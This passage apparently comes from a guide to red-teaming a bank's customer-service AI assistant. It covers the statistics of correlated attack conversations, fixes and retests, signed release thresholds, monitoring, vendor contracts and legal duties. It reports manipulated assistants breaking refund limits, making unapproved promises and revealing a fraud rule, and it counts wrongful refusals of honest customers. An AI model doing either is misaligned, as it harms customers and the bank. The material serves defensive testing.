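The formula treats the 600 conversations as independent, but all 60 attacks on the same outcome face the same tools and instructions. If the refund system has a gap, many refund attacks can succeed. In this round, five successful attacks broke the monthly refund limit, four obtained unapproved promises, two obtained refunds of fees the bank never charged, and one revealed a fraud rule. The other six outcomes had no successful attacks.

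The correction for related trials used on Cisco's results also works here. From these counts, the similarity ρ is about 0.033, and each outcome has 60 conversations:

effective *n* = 600 / (1 + 59 × 0.033) ≈ 200

The 600 conversations therefore provide about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 5%. With only ten outcomes, the estimate of ρ is also rough. If the bank can run more tests, it will learn more from new outcomes, or new versions of the existing ones, than from repeating the same 60 pairs.

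#### What a three-point gate would need

Cisco's regression gate reacts when a rate rises by three percentage points. For a family with 100 conversations and a 5% rate, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 4.3 points

With 200 conversations, the margin falls to about three points. A gate compares two versions, though, and both rates are uncertain, so a three-point margin on the difference takes about 400 conversations per version. The bank would need over 1,000 conversations per version in each family to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 8%.

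The bank sets limits for each outcome instead of using a three-point gate. It also replays old attacks on every new version to see whether they still work.

### Fix the failures and test again

The urgent finding comes first, even though only one tester produced it. The bank makes these changes:

| Failure | First fix |
|---|---|
| Confirms identity details | The account tool no longer gives the assistant those details |
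| Exceeds the monthly refund limit | The refund system rejects anything over the limit |
| Refunds a fee that the bank never charged | The refund system requires a matching charge |
| Reveals a fraud rule | The bank removes the rules from the assistant's documents |
| Promises something unapproved | A new classifier blocks replies that seem to make a commitment |

The first four fixes limit what the assistant can see or do, so they still work if an attacker persuades it to break its rules. The last one relies on a classifier recognising a bad reply. If the bank could retrain the model, it would also use these conversations in a training cycle.

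The bank replays each successful attack ten times, then runs the whole plan again with newly written attacks. It replaces one of the two human testers, because the original pair have already tried their best ideas.

| | First version | After the first fixes | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 600 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated successes on urgent outcomes, of 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
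| Urgent outcomes produced by people in 40 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary conversations wrongly refused, of 200 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Look-alike conversations wrongly refused, of 100 | 6 | 14 | 7 |

If the conversations are independent and the fixes did nothing, a split as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time. But all three remaining successes are unapproved promises, and there were only four of those before the fixes, so there is little evidence that the new classifier helped. It also seems to have caused most of the extra wrongful refusals, because honest customers often ask what the bank can offer them.

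The bank drops the classifier. The assistant now quotes rates only from an approved list and hands compensation requests to staff. The bank then tests everything again. If it had not repeated the harmless conversations, it would have launched an assistant that refused one in seven of the honest customers whose questions resembled an attack.

### The release decision

NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for a go or no-go decision and planning how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The bank wrote its thresholds before the first test so nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

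| Release rule | Final version | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No urgent outcome in 300 conversations each or in 40 hours of expert testing | None | Yes |
| The refund system enforces its own limits | It rejected every forbidden refund | Yes |
| At most one success in 60 for each high-priority outcome | None | Yes |
| At most three successes in 60 for each medium-priority outcome | One promise | Yes |
| At most 2% of ordinary and 10% of look-alike conversations wrongly refused | 1% and 7% | Yes |

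The first rule could reward a team for testing less. If the true success rate for an urgent outcome is 0.2%, a team has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one successful attack in 300 conversations, but only about an 11% chance in 60. The rule therefore has to specify the number of conversations as well as the number of successes.

Passing the rule doesn't prove the assistant is safe either. If no attack succeeds in 300 conversations, the true success rate could still be 1%. At 500 attempts a month, the assistant could reveal five customers' data each month. The bank shouldn't accept that risk just because the assistant passed a test, so its account tool opens only the logged-in customer's account, whatever the assistant requests.

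The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to link test results to risk. A developer estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards prevent. The bank can do a simpler version for refunds. The organised group has 20 accounts, and the refund system pays each one at most $100 a month, so the group can take no more than $2,000 a month even if every attack works. The bank can tolerate that loss while it investigates.

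Its written decision reads:

> We recommend releasing the assistant to 5% of customers for four weeks, with refunds limited to $25. It met all five rules. In the final test, 1 of 600 attack conversations succeeded; each had at most ten turns and 20 messages. None of the 50 prompt-injection tests succeeded, though the true success rate could be as high as 6%. The wrongful-refusal rate for look-alike conversations could be as high as 14%, so staff will review refusals weekly. The head of fraud can switch off refunds at any time.

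The head of fraud signs it, not the product team. The bank attaches the full test details, including the retries, resets and judge.

### After launch

The AI Security Institute recommends monitoring risk continuously during deployment, for example through ongoing tests or a bounty programme for jailbreaks. The bank reviews a random sample of conversations every week, tracks total refunds, and reads customers' reports. It switches off the refund tool if monthly refunds reach twice the expected amount. It takes the whole assistant offline after a single confirmed leak of someone else's data, and customers go back to phoning the bank.

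The bank also tests its own response. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP considers testing an organisation's ability to detect and respond to attacks one of the essential techniques. On one day each quarter, testers attack the assistant without warning the staff who monitor it, and the bank records how long the staff take to notice.

These events require another test:

| Event | What the bank runs |
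|---|---|
| New model version, or a changed setting such as reasoning | The full plan |
| New tool, higher refund limit or new group of customers | A revised list of outcomes, then the full plan |
| New system prompt, classifier or source of documents | Saved attacks, harmless conversations and 600 new attack conversations |
| Successful attack in production, or a new attack family | At least 100 conversations with that attack, spread over all ten outcomes |
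| Six months since the last full test | The full plan |

NIST similarly suggests reassessing a system after fine-tuning it, after connecting it to a new collection of documents, or before using it for something the original tests didn't cover. The vendor may also change the model, so the bank's contract has to require notice of any change.

### Questions for the model vendor

The bank should ask these questions before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor:

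- What are the single-turn and multi-turn success rates for this exact version and these settings, and how many attempts, what attack budget and which judge produced them?
- Which safeguards are on by default, and which can the bank adjust?
- How much notice will the bank get of a new version, and can it keep the old one while it tests?
- How soon will the vendor report a serious jailbreak or incident?
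- May the bank red-team the product, and which account should it use?
- Do the logs show which safeguard blocked a request and which model wrote each reply?
- How long does the vendor keep conversations, and who can read them?
- What happens if the vendor withdraws the model?

The bank can easily forget to ask whether the vendor permits red-teaming. The vendor's monitoring can't distinguish the bank's testers from real attackers, so the vendor might close the account that the bank's live products also use. NIST suggests writing several of these points into the contract, including the right to evaluate the vendor's processes, notice of serious incidents, response times, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

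A bank that hires an outside red team also needs to vet it. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* has separate criteria for simple chatbots and for systems that use tools, and warns about superficial services that only try jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test a real system or just runs a packaged set of prompts. The bank can ask for a redacted record of an earlier test that shows the conversation, the tool calls and what changed in the system behind them.

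### Protecting testers and stored attacks

Testers may spend days reading threats, abuse or descriptions of self-harm. NIST suggests assessing how such material affects the health and wellbeing of people exposed to it. The bank lets testers decline subjects, limits how long they work on the worst ones, and offers counselling. It also gives them written permission that names the systems they may test and the dates, so that nobody mistakes their work for a real attack.

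The saved conversations contain attacks that work on the bank, so the bank encrypts them, keeps them out of ordinary chat and ticketing tools, and logs who opens them. Reports to managers describe each weakness and its effect, and refer to the attack by number without including its text. Most readers need only that, and reports tend to be shared more widely than intended.

The bank still needs the attacks for retests, and NIST recommends a retention policy that preserves the history of tests. The bank keeps the text of each attack for as long as it uses the assistant, then deletes it and keeps only the result. It deletes real customers' conversations much sooner, once staff have rebuilt the attack with invented names and accounts.

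### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers of high-risk systems must make them robust and secure against manipulation. Businesses that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign people to oversee it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. For credit scoring, they were postponed to December 2027.

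The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but it would be if it assessed customers for loans. The Act also requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A bank that launches an assistant under its own name generally counts as its provider, even if it bought the model. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires EU banks to test their IT systems and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers.

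In the United States, California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. If a bank only buys access to a model, neither law requires it to red-team its assistant. State rules for businesses that use AI mostly cover disclosing its use to customers and making automated decisions, such as those on lending.

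Texas law gives businesses a reason to test but doesn't require them to. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain harmful uses of AI, but a company can have a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming. Following NIST's generative AI profile can also help its defence. The profile dates from 2024, and slides from NIST (2026) list revising the framework behind it as one of the agency's tasks, so the bank should record which version it followed.

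None of these laws requires multi-turn tests, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary. But a bank that reveals a customer's account is still subject to ordinary privacy and banking law, however many messages the attacker needed. If a regulator asks what the bank did to prevent it, the bank can show its list of outcomes, its test results and its signed release decision.

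### What a small firm can leave out

A shop with ten employees can manage with far fewer than 1,670 conversations. It can choose its five worst outcomes and three attack families, and have someone hold five conversations for each combination of outcome and attack family. That makes 75 conversations, or about 12 hours at ten minutes each. The tester can judge them by hand instead of using an automated judge. Another 30 harmless conversations would show whether the assistant refuses ordinary customers.

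If none of the 75 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be about 4%, so the shop should rely less on the test and more on strict limits. It can cap refunds in the payment system, keep private data away from the assistant, and send unusual requests to a person. The shop should also save every successful attack, repeat the test when the model changes, and make sure someone on every shift knows how to switch the assistant off.
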